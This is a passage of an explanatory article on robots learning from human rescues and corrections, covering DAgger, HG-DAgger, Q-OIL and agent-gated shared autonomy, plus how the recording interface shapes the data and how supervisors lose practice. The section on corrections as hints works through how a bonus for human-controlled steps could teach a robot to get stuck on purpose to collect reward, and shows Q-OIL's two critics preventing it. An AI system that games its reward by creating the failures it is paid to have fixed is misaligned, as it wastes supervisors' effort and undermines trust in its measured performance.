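Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The partly trained policy acts, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy reaches. The software adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

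Labelling every situation is awkward for a person. A driver whose steering wheel has no effect can't feel the car respond, and steers worse as a result. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore proposed a human-gated version, in which the person decides when to take control:

1. The system acts while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when the system gets into trouble, and keeps full control until it is safe again.
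3. The software records what the system sensed and what the person did during the rescue.
4. It adds the recording to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. The new policy acts, and the person watches for trouble again.

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control with a button. In simulation, the policy improved faster and more steadily than with DAgger. They acknowledge that the method doesn't suit tasks where people can't recognise danger and react quickly, which would rule out many jobs done over a slow connection.

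The loop can also run while the robot is working. The system in *Training in Deployment* (2026) retrains in the background and gives the robot its updated policy between attempts.

### Three lessons from one rescue

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a rescue shows the corrective action, but also implies that the behaviour just before it was poor and that any behaviour the person left alone was good enough. Using all three kinds of information, their system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving.

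Suppose a robot drives through a tunnel for 60 seconds and stops in a narrow passage, and a supervisor then takes 10 seconds to drive it out. The software could copy the supervisor's 10 seconds of driving, mark the 5 seconds before the takeover as bad and accept the first 55 as good enough, but each of these choices may be wrong.

The rescuer's driving may be a poor example, like the novices' waypoints that reduced the area the tunnel robot covered. Even a skilful rescue can be hard to learn from if the rescuer used information the robot lacks. If a supervisor steers around a pothole that the robot's sensors can't detect, the recording contains a swerve for no apparent reason.

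Blaming the robot's actions in the last few seconds before a takeover only works if the person took over promptly, as Spencer and colleagues assume in their model. If the robot took the wrong branch 40 seconds before the takeover, the software would count that choice as acceptable and penalise the robot's final actions instead. People also intervene for reasons that have little to do with what the robot just did, such as a bad mood, which one operator in the field trials admitted to.

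A lack of intervention counts as approval only if someone was watching and willing to act. Most people in the third tunnel did not intervene when the robot took a wrong turn, and nearly half of the first operators of the listening character never took over. A system that treated those operators' inaction as approval would have learned that long, awkward pauses were fine.

The moments before a rescue contain information that the rescue itself doesn't. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes software that predicts when a robot arm needs correcting. A version trained on moments during corrections never activated in ten runs without a person, while one trained on the moments just before corrections activated in all ten. But in a task where the robot inserted a marker pen, the second version identified only 17 of 36 new occasions when a person had begun to correct the robot.

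A system can also learn from where people step in. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult stretch of a task and hand back control once it is through. The paper's training method gives extra weight to what people do during these interventions.

### How good are people's corrections?

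Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people with experience controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. To judge the supervisors' corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference program for each task and used it to estimate how much closer an action brought the robot to success.

People tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled. A rule that looked for stalled progress predicted their interventions better than one that looked for bad individual actions. But people intervened at only 17.5 percent of the moments the rule flagged, and it missed about 39 percent of their interventions, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

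The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, and about 30 percent of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. These scores depend on the reference program, which may score a workable solution too low if it differs from the program's own. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that people and robots sometimes used different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that every correction is right.

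### Corrections as hints

Q-OIL uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from rewards. The robot gets a reward for completing the task, and the software adds a small bonus for every step a person controlled, which makes the robot more likely to act as the person did in similar situations. As people intervene less, the steps with a bonus become a smaller share of the data, and the reward for the task matters more. The method also trains the robot to copy people's actions directly, but gives this little weight.

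A bonus for being rescued could teach the robot to get stuck. Suppose completing a task is worth 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. If the robot will succeed in 10 steps, that reward is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, now. Suppose instead that it gets stuck, a person controls it for the next 5 steps, and it succeeds after 20 steps in total. The reward is then worth only 0.12. But with a bonus of 0.2 for each step under human control, getting stuck would be worth 0.86.

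Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, programs that estimate how much reward an action will lead to:

task value = reward + γ × (task value of the next step)

guided value = reward + bonus + γ × (task value of the next step)

Here γ is the discount for delay, 0.9 in the example. The robot uses the guided value to choose its actions. Because the second formula calculates future reward from the task value, the bonus raises the guided value of the person's own actions but not of the steps that led to the rescue. Getting stuck is still worth only 0.12. In simulations, raising the bonus reduced performance with a single critic, but performance stayed stable with two, even when the bonus was 50 times as large.

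Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL on three tasks with a real robot arm, including unbuttoning a shirt. They report 10 to 50 percent higher success than with other methods and almost 30 percent less human effort. They also trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combines copying and reinforcement learning but gives no bonus.

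| Two-armed robot | Q-OIL | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle in pocket, successful attempts | 50% | 0% |
| Coffee beans, successful attempts | 70% | 30% |
| Bottle, training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Coffee beans, training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The difference in the bottle result is large, with 15 successes in 30 attempts compared with none. The coffee result comes from ten attempts per method, too few to rule out chance. One person supervised all the training on the single-armed robot, so those gains may partly reflect that person's way of helping. The advantage also depends on the supervisor. In simulations where the corrections came from a program that always succeeded, methods that just copied the program were competitive.

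### A system that requests its own rescues

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, presented at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a robot that learns from people's judgments without copying their actions. A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to request help. The person then says whether the request was justified, takes control for a few steps and says whether this rescue went better than the previous one. Xue and colleagues assume that people can judge a rescue more reliably than they can perform one.

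The gating agent uses these judgements to learn when a request is worthwhile. The robot's policy learns only from the requests. It receives a penalty of 1 for the action just before each handover and nothing for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations that call for help. The person's driving gets the robot out of trouble, but the policy doesn't learn to imitate it.

The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience with it. They added random delays and sudden speed changes to make the students' control worse. After training, the car completed 40 percent of its test drives, compared with 19 percent for the next best method. The students were involved in 39.5 percent of the training steps, while the next best method required them to watch throughout. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration required at 1.6 instead of 4.7,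 and their anxiety at 2.0 instead of 4.3.

The car still failed most of its test drives. Its safety cost per drive, which counts events such as collisions and leaving the road, was also higher, at 5.8 compared with 3.9, perhaps because it drove further. People judge only the requests the gating agent makes, so if the agent misses a danger, nobody points it out and the policy gets no penalty for driving into it.

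*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and has a program choose the corrective action as well as the timing. People remain only as a safety backstop.

### The interface determines the data

A robot can learn from a rescue only what the interface records. The table shows this for the robot that stopped in front of a wide wall.

| The supervisor's help | What the software can record | What is missing |
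|---|---|---|
| Drives the robot around the wall | Every movement | Why the person chose that side |
| Marks a waypoint past the end of the wall | The choice of route | How to steer there |
| Answers "blocked" to a query about a gap | A label for the sensor readings | What to do next |

A few seconds of driving can produce hundreds of recorded movements, but they all come from one rescue and suit one kind of robot. A waypoint produces only one example, but robots with different wheels or legs could also learn from it. This makes waypoints attractive for the University of Michigan's off-road vehicle project, which plans to reuse the ones people set. The software should also record whether the robot got free, because a waypoint too close to the middle of the wall is an example of what to avoid.

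Labels are the easiest to collect and reuse, which also makes wrong ones dangerous. If a company trained its software on answers like the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin, the mistake could affect every car that runs the software.

Direct control can add its own errors to the data. *ROVE* (2026) cites work showing that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Teegavarapu and colleagues reduced this risk for their two-armed robot with a second pair of arms that copied its movements, so a person who grabbed them started from the robot's current position.

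Other interfaces collect smaller corrections. *FlowCorrect* (2026) lets people nudge the robot briefly instead of taking over, to keep their workload low. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), a headset shows the robot's planned movement in the real room, and the person can take over before the robot carries it out. The software stores the rejected plan together with what the person did from the same position. This pair records a preference between two actions, which a joystick recording alone doesn't. But the robot never carried out the rejected plan, so nobody knows whether it would have failed.

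### Fewer rescues, less practice?

If the training works, people have less to do. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the last round produced fewer recorded actions than the others because the car had learned to avoid trouble. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice therefore also applies to learning systems, and it applies more strongly as they improve.

Suppose a robot needs 20 rescues a shift and training eliminates 18 of them. The two that remain are probably the hardest, because the robot has had plenty of chances to learn from the easy ones. If the company then gives each supervisor ten times as many robots, supervisors will again handle 20 rescues a shift, but new ones will no longer have easy cases to learn on.

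Less practice could also make the training data worse, since the robot would be learning to handle its hardest situations from people who are out of practice. Q-OIL limits the harm from a bad correction but still needs some good ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how the robots improved, not whether their supervisors got better or worse at rescuing them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

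Companies could keep older versions of a robot's policy and run them in a simulator for supervisors to rescue. An old version still makes the mistakes that the current one has learned to avoid, so a new supervisor could practise 20 easy rescues in an afternoon before dealing with a hard one.
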